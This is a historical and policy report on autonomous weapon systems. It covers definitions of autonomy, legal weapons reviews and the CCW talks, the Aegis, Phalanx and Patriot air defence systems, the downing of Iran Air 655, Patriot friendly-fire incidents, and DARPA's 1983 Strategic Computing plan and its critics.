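# Why ethical review of military autonomy has usually come after the weapons, and what that suggests for frontier AI

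## Autonomous weapons, kinds of review, and how to measure lateness

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles closing on a ship, which the US Navy introduced in 1980. The US Department of Defense did not issue a policy on autonomy in weapons until 2012, 32 years later, and the international talks that began in 2013 under a United Nations convention have yet to produce a binding rule. People outside the military now also ask whether rules usually come after the weapons, including those trying to write norms for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The answer depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon, what counts as a review, and the date from which lateness is measured.

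### Who does what in an attack

An attack with a modern weapon has several steps. A person or machine searches an area for possible targets, identifies what turns up (a missile, an airliner, a flock of birds), selects the object to strike, and engages it, the military term for attacking. Engineers divide the work more finely. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, list tracking, cueing, prioritising, the timing of the shot, homing and detonation as separate tasks. A machine can do any of these while people do the rest.

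Machines took over some of them long ago. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then steered itself towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Scharre and Horowitz do not count the Wren as an autonomous weapon, because a submarine crew had already found the ship and decided to sink it. Their classification depends on who selects the target. Military writers describe the different arrangements by the operator's place in a "loop" of decisions.

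| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Machine or person | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine proposes, person judges | Machine, by preset rules | Machine, by preset rules |
| Select | Person | Machine, while a person watches | Machine |
| Engage | Person orders the attack; the weapon may home in by itself | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine, and nobody can stop it |

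A person can be in the loop without seeing the target. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has only radar data, speed, altitude and any identification signals to go on. The pilot still chooses that specific aircraft, or group of aircraft, to attack.

Weapons with a person on the loop are called human-supervised. Scharre and Horowitz found that at least 30 countries operated or were developing such weapons in 2015, nearly all to shoot down incoming missiles and rockets when there is no time for a person to approve each shot. They concede that an operator may be unable to prevent a first mistaken shot and can only stop the ones after it. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a supervisor is in effect out of the loop when a machine decides in nanoseconds using information the supervisor cannot access. Weapons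 that leave people out of the loop by design are rarer. The main example is the loitering munition, an expendable drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and dives into it. Whoever launches one in its autonomous mode chooses the area and the class of target, such as enemy radars, but not the specific target.

### Two definitions

The US definition, which dates from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), covers weapons with a person on the loop as well as those with a person out of it. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or "semi-autonomous" depends on how specific the human's choice of target was. Under the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an operator selects a target by picking out a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not by telling a weapon to hit any tank of a given model. The policy excludes landmines, though they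 seem to fit the definition because nobody chooses who steps on one. Scharre and Horowitz give the usual reason, which is that a mine is simple and stays where someone put it.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a doctrine note on drones, uses a different definition, under which an autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system would take in its surroundings, weigh alternatives and act on its own choice. Its general behaviour would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be. A system that follows a set of rules, however intricate, is only "automated". The note observes that no unmanned aircraft then in service or development anywhere was autonomous by this definition, and the Phalanx would not be either. If no weapon yet met the definition, ethical review of autonomous weapons could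 hardly have been late.

Few outsiders liked the British wording. Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, reads it as describing something close to general, human-like artificial intelligence, and doubts that any state would want a weapon whose actions it could not predict. When the ministry replaced the 2011 note, it kept the phrase about higher-level intent and repeated a promise not to develop autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36, named after a treaty article on weapons reviews, objected in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* that a promise not to build something that may never be possible does not restrict weapons already close to completion. The ministry began to loosen its definition in 2018, which the group's *Shifting definitions* (2018) attributes to pressure from campaigners and a House of Lords committee.

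China offered an even narrower definition that year, when it endorsed a ban on using autonomous weapons. One of its five conditions was that nobody could switch the weapon off once it had started, and Wyatt points out that this alone would exclude the Phalanx. This report uses the US definition because writers on the subject cite it most and it covers existing weapons, although the political scientist Heather Roff has objected that "select" and "engage" are both open to interpretation.

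### Four kinds of review

People who complain that review came late may mean any of four different activities. The oldest is the legal weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers conduct the review, sometimes in a standing committee with doctors and engineers available to advise. The duty begins at the study stage, so a review can start before the weapon is built.

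Lawyers test a weapon against existing law. American reviewers ask whether it is meant to cause needless injury, whether it is indiscriminate by nature, and whether it belongs to a class that a specific rule prohibits. These questions don't cover whether a machine ought to select targets, so a weapon can pass easily without anyone considering that ethical question.

Whether the lawyers can stop a programme depends on the country. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine states, based on answers from governments. In Belgium the committee's opinion is advisory, though commanders usually follow it. In the Netherlands a commission advises the defence minister, whose decision binds the armed forces. The commission has cleared very few weapons without conditions, and its staff warn applicants early of a coming refusal so that applicants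 can withdraw the request or submit a different weapon. Switzerland cannot make a final purchase without confirmation that the weapon is lawful. An American reviewer gives an opinion on legality but generally cannot, acting alone, attach conditions to a weapon's use.

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but few are known to carry out reviews. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites an estimate from a 2019 article that fewer than 20 countries do. The true number may be higher, since many governments say nothing about their procedures, but Buchan still concludes that many parties are probably in breach of their obligation. The United States and Israel are not parties, but both conduct reviews as a matter of policy. The American requirement dates from 1974, three years before the Protocol and six before the Phalanx.

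Defence ministries have a separate approval process, in which officials and officers decide at set points whether a project goes ahead, based on cost, need and performance, and can cancel it. Most of these decisions have nothing to do with autonomy. Since 2012, however, US policy has required a senior review for some autonomous weapons. Two under secretaries and a top military officer must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it reaches operational units. The official flow chart includes a box that reads "Do not develop or field the system," so the review can formally stop a programme. But Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that a 2019 congressional research report identified no weapon that had been through the process.

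Public ethical debate has no appointed reviewers and no fixed place in a weapon's development. Campaigners, philosophers, engineers, clergy and members of parliament can start debating a weapon whenever they learn of it or imagine it. They cannot cancel it themselves, so they have to influence people who can. Their influence is hard to measure, but it is not zero. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) lists pressure from civil society among the obstacles to further autonomy, because it makes such weapons politically awkward for governments. Secrecy limits the debate at the early stages, when a programme would be cheapest to change.

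Finally, treaty talks between governments can produce the strongest result, a rule that binds many states at once, even before a weapon exists. But a treaty stops a programme only in the states that join it.

### The CCW and its consensus rule

Talks on autonomous weapons have taken place mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which deals with weapons that may cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. It opened for signature in 1981 and entered into force in 1983. Its prohibitions and restrictions are in attached protocols, each on one kind of weapon, and a state is bound only by the protocols it has accepted. The parties would normally make a rule on autonomous weapons by adding a new protocol.

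The 128 parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes if no delegation formally objects. A single objection is enough to block a new protocol or the mandate to negotiate one, so a government that dislikes the likely outcome can stop the work before drafting begins. Wyatt lists seven states that observers believe are developing autonomous weapons: the United States, South Korea, China, Russia, India, the United Kingdom and Israel. All seven are parties and can object. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged governments to back a negotiating mandate there and reminded them that they had a procedural option if consensus failed.

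One argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps the main military powers in the talks, and a treaty they have accepted is more useful than one they ignore. But the rule also lets the states with the most advanced programmes set the pace.

### The life of a weapon and the review lag

A weapon begins as a concept, in a staff paper or a company's proposal. Engineers then build a prototype and test it. Next, a government signs a contract that commits serious money to development or production. US policy uses the term "formal development", which starts only after the basic technology has matured. The weapon is fielded when operational units receive it for real use rather than for trials and exercises. It may not be used in combat until years later, if ever. Many weapons are also exported, and one government's policy then no longer determines how they are used. For example, 25 navies had the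 Phalanx by 2015.

The review lag is the number of years from a weapon's first fielding to the first official rule or review concerned with autonomy itself. It is negative if the rule or review came first. The count starts at fielding because fielding usually leaves a public record and marks the point when a weapon stops being an experiment that a ministry can quietly drop. Lateness could also be measured from the concept, the prototype or the first use in war, but concepts are hard to date, prototypes are often secret, and many weapons are never fired in war.

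For the Phalanx the sum is short. The Navy introduced the gun in 1980, and the Pentagon's policy carries the date 21 November 2012:

2012 − 1980 = 32 years.

The measured lag depends heavily on the words "concerned with autonomy itself." If the American legal reviews of 1974 counted, the lag would be minus six years, and if only a treaty counted, it would be 46 years and still growing. The lag also doesn't measure how strict the rule was. The 2012 policy, which ends the Phalanx's lag, let human-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships go through ordinary approval without senior review, so it imposed few requirements on the Phalanx.

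### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known account of why control tends to come late is by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, whose book *The Social Control of Technology* appeared in 1980, the year the Phalanx entered service. Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows its effects well enough to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, factories, budgets and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. In one of the book's examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century took the car's most serious problem to be the dust it raised from untarred roads. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies they can correct cheaply once mistakes show, and to be wary of those with long lead times and large sunk costs, which most major weapons have.

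Critics have questioned Collingridge's assumptions. Arie Rip and Johan Schot, Dutch scholars of technology assessment, rejected the idea of a single early stage and a single late one, because design goes on for years and users and opponents can contribute what they learn throughout. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt argued in 2010 that more can be known early than Collingridge allowed, since people who fund and build a technology have purposes that others can judge before any effects appear. Audley Genus and Andy Stirling complained in 2018 that later writers quote the dilemma and neglect Collingridge's remedies. The point about purposes matters especially for weapons. The designers of a gun meant to fire by itself at incoming missiles knew from the start that it would select its own targets, even if they could not know how it would behave with friendly aircraft nearby.

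## Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot: automatic defence systems, 1969 to 2005

Navies automated their defences because crews could not react fast enough to incoming missiles. In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made anti-ship missiles. Designers soon built missiles that flew only a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are close. An antenna 20 metres above the water can detect a missile at a height of 3 metres from about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile covers that distance in under a minute and a half. In that time the crew has to notice it, decide that it is hostile, choose a weapon and hit it. A gun with an effective range of 1.5 kilometres can engage the missile only for about the last five seconds.

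### From radar contact to launch

Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles so that one team in the ship's combat information centre can deal with many aircraft at once. When the radar detects an object, the computers open a numbered "track" that records its course, speed and altitude. The ship sends a radio query called IFF, for "identification, friend or foe", and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. An operator, or a rule stored in the computers, then labels the track as friendly, unknown or assumed enemy. To attack the aircraft, the officer coordinating air defence assigns a missile and a guidance radar, the captain turns a firing key, and another operator authorises the launch. In its last seconds of flight, the missile homes in on the guidance radar's signal reflected from the target.

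Crews make many of these decisions in advance by loading rules that the Navy calls doctrine. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives the settings of one cruiser, the USS Vincennes. The ship's computers queried every track beyond 5 nautical miles once a minute. They labelled an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it flew very high at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, and they alerted an operator when an inbound aircraft was 45 to 55 miles away and again at 15 to 30 miles.

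Doctrine can also cover the launch. In manual mode, people carry out each step. In semi-automatic mode, the computers work out how to hit the target and a person orders each shot. In the mode crews call Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that matches the rules the captain has approved, unless someone stops it. A crew can use Auto-Special for one kind of threat, such as fast, low-flying missiles, and keep people in charge of everything else.

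Phalanx is simpler. One mount carries a search radar, a tracking radar, a computer and a rapid-firing gun. The computer searches for fast objects closing on the ship, tracks both the target and the gun's bullets, and corrects the aim until the bullets hit. The crew can leave it on automatic, require their permission before it fires, or stop it with a hold-fire control.

Patriot, the US Army's land-based equivalent, consists of a radar, a control station and several launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. It began as a 1961 concept, according to Norsk Luftvern's *The Patriot missile system's transformation from Cold War concept to modern hypersonic interceptor* (2025), an article on an air defence website.

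| System | Start | Early trial | Fielding | Years from fielding to the Pentagon's 2012 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 1969 (main contract to RCA) | 1974, on a trials ship | 1983 | 29 |
| Phalanx | about 1970 | 1973, on a destroyer | 1980 | 32 |
| Patriot | 1961 (concept) | 1975, against a drone | 1984 | 28 |

### What officials examined before fielding

The Pentagon's legal reviews did not cover whether a machine ought to select targets. No official review of that question from before Aegis and Phalanx were fielded has come to light. Officials mainly wanted to know whether the weapons worked, and even the testing of that had gaps. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes a 1988 report on Aegis by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office. RCA had done some of the testing at a land site in New Jersey that could not fire missiles,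 on a different version from the one the Navy received. On the test ranges, mock attackers came from a predictable area, and crews could guess that a test was about to start when other aircraft left. The auditors also found that the Army had put Patriot into production although tests had shown major problems.

Sailors had little say in the design. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, argued in the mid-1970s that the display should show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA left the indicator out. Operators in combat had to work out the change themselves by subtracting an earlier altitude reading from a later one. Jaffe recalled that after RCA sent the Navy the software specification to review, the Navy came back for one meeting of a few hours.

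Patriot is a partial exception, because the Army did study its automatic mode before fielding. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), who worked on the system for more than 35 years as an Army engineering psychologist, reports that a contractor's engineer told him the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a short-lived 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything on Safeguard's radar was a target, and the risk of a mistake mattered less than the threat from the warheads. Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, in air it shared with friendly and civilian aircraft. The early studies indicated that the automatic mode was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When the first units received Patriot in January 1984, they were told not to use the automatic mode.

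### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, could reconstruct those minutes almost second by second because Aegis had recorded its radar data and most of the buttons that operators pressed.

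| | What the ship's computers held | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, about 12,900 feet at launch | Descending, about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF code | Civilian only | Military, of a kind that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Path | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles off its centre | Veering out of the airway to attack |

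The crew expected an attack. Intelligence had warned of Iranian action around the 4 July holiday, and the regional command had standing instructions to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification operator queried the airliner on a separate device, but left the device's range setting on the airfield for almost 90 seconds after the Airbus had moved on, so it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague typed "F-14" next to the track on a large screen. One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers III, raised a hand to show he had heard.

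In the last half-minute another operator repeatedly called out that the aircraft was losing height, although that operator's own console showed it climbing. Fogarty thought the operator might have read out the shrinking distance and been taken to mean altitude. The large screens in front of Rogers could not display altitude. Rogers was mostly watching the gunboats, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had just thrown books and equipment off the desks. The air warfare officer beside Rogers passed the report on without looking at a nearby console that showed the correct altitude.

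People controlled the launch, and the sequence of their actions rules out the fully automatic setting. The operator in charge of missiles pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times without result, because the coordinating officer kept pressing "engage" without having selected a weapon and so had not completed the authorisation. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05 GMT, and the first missile left 17 seconds later. Of the ship's two Phalanx guns, one was broken and the other was on automatic with its hold-fire control on.

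Fogarty's report found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if the computers had been his only source of information. It accused no one in the Navy of negligence and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly over a gunfight. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led the operator to unconsciously distort data to fit an expected attack, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The findings contradicted the first public account by Admiral William Crowe, the country's senior military officer. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Crowe had described a plane diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor. *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, in *Time*, reported that naval officers had feared the inquiry would discredit Aegis.

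The crew had misread displays that RCA and the Navy had designed, so it was too simple to clear the system of blame. Ding counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the 153-page report and none to RCA. The psychologist Richard Pew told Congress that designers decide what to automate when they choose a system's basic architecture, and that they should study the operators at that stage. Crowe himself asked for better displays, including one that would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which Jaffe had wanted more than a decade earlier.

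It is still unclear whether the crew mistook another aircraft's data for the airliner's. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers, 4474 and 4131. The computers kept 4131, and 4474 was then reassigned to an American carrier aircraft more than 100 miles away. Captain Kristen Dotterway later argued that crew members who asked about 4474 may have received that aircraft's data. Fogarty had concluded that no such mix-up occurred. But his report's timeline shows that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds when it belonged to a plane flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew reported for the airliner.

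Fogarty recommended a study of stress in the crews of highly computerised ships, and the head of US Central Command, General George Crist, wanted battle simulations to measure how people performed when overloaded. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which tested new displays and ways of training teams to catch each other's errors. None of the published recommendations dealt with how much of an attack a crew may hand over to the computers.

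### Patriot and the operators who trusted it

Patriot crews had been instructed not to use the system's automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War they used it against Iraqi Scuds. The Army had by then upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to approve each step. Even in this role, the automation had a fault. Patriot's clock lost precision when the computer ran for a long time without a restart, and a battery failed to intercept the Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. Technicians already knew of the error and had written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long.

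Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991. The Army still came home pleased with the automatic mode and kept using it, while reducing its crews' experience and training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the consequences, but the people who developed the system and its training did not act on it.

The next war with Iraq began in March 2003. On the 23rd a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The system had classified their aircraft as a missile that homes on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

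After the Tornado's loss, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before any shot. On 2 April radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready allowed it to fire, and one did. Near the end of its flight the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

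In a summary of its inquiry, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, judged Patriot a success against missiles because crews had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, and none had done any damage. It named three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Batteries received too little information from other radars and could be "very much alone". The operating procedures were "largely automatic", and operators had been trained to trust the software.

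That trust was dangerous because Patriot's procedures were suited to a heavy missile attack, but by the panel's count crews faced only nine missiles in 30 days, along with about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With some 60 batteries operating, there may have been millions of chances to mistake a friendly plane for a threat, so even a very small error rate would kill someone. The panel asked for more oversight and control by operators, and for changes to software, displays and training to support this. SpaceNews reported that the panel had found Patriot was given too much autonomy, although the panel's own word was "automatic".

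Hawley, whom the Army asked to investigate after the shootdowns, doubts that operators can provide this control. Supervising Patriot means watching a screen on which almost nothing happens and stepping in within seconds when something does. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at this kind of work, and training helps only if it presents hard cases, but the Army had drilled routines. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much, and similar errors kept appearing in tests. Hawley thinks an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Hawley would still keep the automatic mode, because a mass missile attack would overwhelm any crew that had to approve each shot.

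Hawley also mentions a legal requirement, about 20 years old in 2017, that such systems stay under "positive human control". Nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and in Hawley's experience the requirement had little effect on design or use. Patriot's review lag depends on what counts as the first rule or review. It is 28 years if measured to the Pentagon's 2012 policy, 21 to the Defense Science Board's summary, and roughly 13 to the legal requirement. If the Army's 1984 instruction counts, there was no lag. This suggests that lateness was not the whole problem, because the Army examined the automatic mode in time and restricted it, then abandoned the restriction once the mode proved useful in a war.

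### Did these weapons set a standard?

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) argues that air defence systems had already lowered the standard for human control by the time diplomats began to discuss one. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 systems and examined accidents with four, including the two described here. As machines took over more tasks, they write, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, with very little to do most of the time and an impossibly complex task in an emergency. Governments saw the problems, adjusted their procedures and went on automating. Bode and Watts call the result an unspoken norm, a shared idea of what is appropriate that grows out of practice without any government stating it. They fear it will weaken the treaty talks, because a state can call a person at a console "human control" and point to decades of precedent.

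In their view, meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it fails, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's judgement in the time available. The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked at least the last of these. The Vincennes case fits less well, because the ship's computers had the right altitude and people overrode it with a wrong one. The passengers might have lived if the crew had relied more on the machine.

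Many military writers reply that these weapons are a special case. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that they are mostly defensive, work under human supervision, and are meant to fire by themselves only when people have no time to respond. A contributor to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that a person in the loop sometimes makes a system work worse, and gives ship self-defence as an example. In May 1987, for instance, the frigate USS Stark had its Phalanx on standby when an Iraqi jet hit the ship with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* adds that designers, and the planners who decide where a weapon may operate, also exercise control long before an operator uses it.

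The reply is convincing for Phalanx, whose targets are fast, close and heading for the ship. It is weaker for Patriot, which was also defensive and supervised when it killed three friendly airmen. Patriot's automatic mode came from a system with a much narrower job, and crews then used it in crowded airspace. Jaffe lost the argument over the altitude indicator, which shows how little say the future users of Aegis had in its design.

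The military sometimes tightened control, however. After White's death the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and in 2017 it still had to approve every Patriot shot.

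## Unmanned combat vehicles and aircraft, from DARPA's 1983 programme to the X-47B

Aegis and Patriot were in service for years before officials outside the programmes asked how much of an attack a machine should run. Robot combat vehicles and aircraft drew objections much sooner. Computer scientists were criticising the first big American programme little more than a year after it began, when its machines were still only plans.

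### The 1983 plan and its critics

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds speculative research for the Pentagon. In *Strategic Computing*, a plan dated 28 October 1983, it proposed to spend about $600 million over five years on computers that could see, understand speech and reason. It imagined "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that would carry out long-range reconnaissance and attack missions. The Army would get a robot vehicle, the Air Force a computerised assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle. According to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), DARPA's managers included these projects to satisfy the generals and justify the money to Congress.

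The Army's vehicle was to cross up to 50 kilometres of open country at speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour. It would plan a route from a digital map and change the plan when it met an obstacle. DARPA listed weapons delivery among the possible missions, along with reconnaissance and resupply. The navigation software would need about 6,500 rules and would have to apply 7,000 a second, while existing programs averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vision system would need at least 10 billion instructions a second, about 250 times the speed of the most powerful conventional computers of 1983.

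DARPA began its case for smarter machines with a radar failure in a recent war. Four planes flew in together and then fanned out, and the radar's automatic tracking computer kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Programmers at home needed several days to write a correction, test it and send it to the front. DARPA proposed expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a list of rules. People could change the rules quickly, and the program could display the reasoning behind a decision.

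Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) drew the opposite conclusion from failures of this kind. Staff at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto who feared a nuclear war had started the group in 1981. The magazine Computers and People (1985) reprinted an assessment of DARPA's plan by three of the group's leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman. They accepted that artificial intelligence was powerful and did not object to military projects as such. But they argued that every computer system can respond properly only to a limited range of situations, and that war keeps producing situations nobody planned for.

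Their evidence came from the systems that warned the United States of nuclear attack. These had raised false alarms over a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip and a training tape loaded on the wrong drive. People had caught the mistakes because they had common sense and enough time to use it. The expert systems of the day had less common sense than a small child, the paper argued, and programmers could probably never write common sense down. Someone giving a friend directions to a house doesn't mention fallen trees or flat tyres, because the friend will cope, and nobody can list in advance everything the friend might have to deal with.

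They also quoted DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, from a 1984 exchange with senators about lasers in space that might have to fire before anyone could reach the president. Senator Joseph Biden began a question by supposing that the president made a mistake. Cooper said, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden replied that he no longer wanted Cooper to run the programme.

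The assessment was strongest on nuclear weapons, where one uncorrected error could start a war. It was weaker on the Army's vehicle, whose errors would have only local effects and which might make fewer of them than a frightened crew. On the larger question of security, DARPA's answer was that intelligent weapons would help outnumbered American forces hold off a massed attack, and so make a major war less likely.

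Gary Chapman, CPSR's executive director, applied the argument to soldiers. Stanford University's *Arguments For*, part of a student website on autonomous weapons, summarises his essay from CPSR's newsletter. The Pentagon hoped machines would make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces and a shrinking pool of young American men, and spare it unpopular casualties. Chapman warned that soldiers would be left "at the mercy of the reliability of complex high technology weapons systems".

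Other writers asked who would answer for a machine's mistakes. Stanford University's *Bibliography* lists "Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibility", a January 1985 piece in the computer magazine *Byte*. According to Stanford University's *History & Development of Autonomous Weapons*, the word "autonomous" implies that the weapon is to blame. The same page summarises Jack Beusmans and Karen Wieckert's argument that responsibility should stay with the officer who orders a weapon's use, the operator who decides to use it, and the designers who determine how it recognises a target. Philosophers took up the same problem about 20 years later.

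### Why the argument faded

In May 1985 DARPA's test vehicle, which was large, eight-wheeled and full of computers, followed a road near Denver for about a kilometre at little more than walking pace. Two years later it crossed some 600 metres of rough ground at about 3 kilometres an hour. This was impressive engineering, but far short of the target of 50 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour, and DARPA wound the project down in the late 1980s. Strategic Computing as a whole had cost about $1 billion by 1993. In *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, Salisbury (2020) asked whether the small steps forward had been worth the money.

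The critics had predicted that the machines would not work as promised. They were right for the time being, which left them no weapon to oppose. CPSR's members had argued among themselves about whether to call military computing wrong or unworkable. Smith wanted them to concentrate on the technical limits, and mostly they did. This gave them authority with the press and the public, but a prediction of failure offers little guidance once a later version works. The argument about responsibility would still have applied to a weapon that worked, but it attracted less attention and was hypothetical while no weapon was close to service.

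Finn and DuPont give other reasons for CPSR's change of direction. The end of the Cold War eased much of the fear that had led people to join. Membership fell from 3,100 in 1988–89 to 2,100 in 1991, early foundation grants had ended, and Chapman left. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group that campaigned for freedom online, gave CPSR $275,000 earmarked for work on civil liberties, the largest donation in CPSR's history. Jeff Johnson, a board member, argued in 1991 that it was a mistake to assume people had lost interest in military software. But CPSR turned to privacy and the internet, and organised opposition to robot weapons in American computing largely lapsed for more than a decade.

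### Aircraft that could fly themselves

Engineers had more success with aircraft, which don't have to avoid ditches or trees. In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' deep-strike aircraft be unmanned by 2010, and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. Boeing was already building the X-45A, a tailless jet about the size of a small fighter, for DARPA and the Air Force. The Navy later paid Northrop Grumman to build a larger aircraft, the X-47B, that could operate from a carrier.

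| Date | Aircraft | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May 2002 | X-45A | First flight, in California |
| April 2004 | X-45A | First bomb drop, with an inert 250-pound guided bomb |
| August 2007 | X-47B | Navy contract for two aircraft, worth about $636 million |
| February 2011 | X-47B | First flight, in California |
| May 2013 | X-47B | First launch from a carrier, the USS George H. W. Bush |
| July 2013 | X-47B | First landing on a carrier |
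| April 2015 | X-47B | First refuelling in flight, from a crewed tanker |

The X-45A released its bomb only after an operator on the ground gave consent. In a test in February 2005, two X-45As on patrol were alerted to a simulated air-defence site and determined between them which was better placed to attack it. One turned towards the target, and the operator then authorised the strike. Neither was an autonomous weapon system by the US definition, because a person had approved the particular target. The Pentagon ended the joint programme in 2006. The Air Force funded other aircraft, and the Navy continued alone.

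An operator on the ship gave the X-47B instructions by mouse and keyboard, such as permission to land, and its computers flew it. To land, the computers compared the aircraft's satellite-navigation position with the ship's many times a second, followed the moving deck, and adjusted the throttle and control surfaces until the hook caught a wire. On 10 July 2013 the aircraft landed on the ship twice. On a third approach it detected a fault in one of its navigation computers, broke off and flew to an airfield ashore.

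The X-47B had two bays with room for about 4,500 pounds of weapons, but it carried none in its tests, and it did not search for or select targets. The word "autonomous" in its publicity referred to flying. Even so, it became a symbol of future killer robots. In January 2012 the Los Angeles Times ran a story about it and asked in the headline who would be accountable for a drone with no pilot anywhere.

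### Arkin, Sparrow and the case for a ban

By then a second debate was well under way. Holland Michel and Gettinger (2016), in *The Drone Revolution Revisited*, recall that few people talked seriously about robots in war in 2009, but that by 2012 the subject was constantly in the news. They attribute the change to President Obama's expansion of drone strikes and Peter Singer's 2009 book *Wired for War*. Those strikes used remotely piloted aircraft whose crews picked the targets, which means that much of the public's interest in autonomous weapons came from aircraft that were not autonomous. The main philosophical arguments had already been published.

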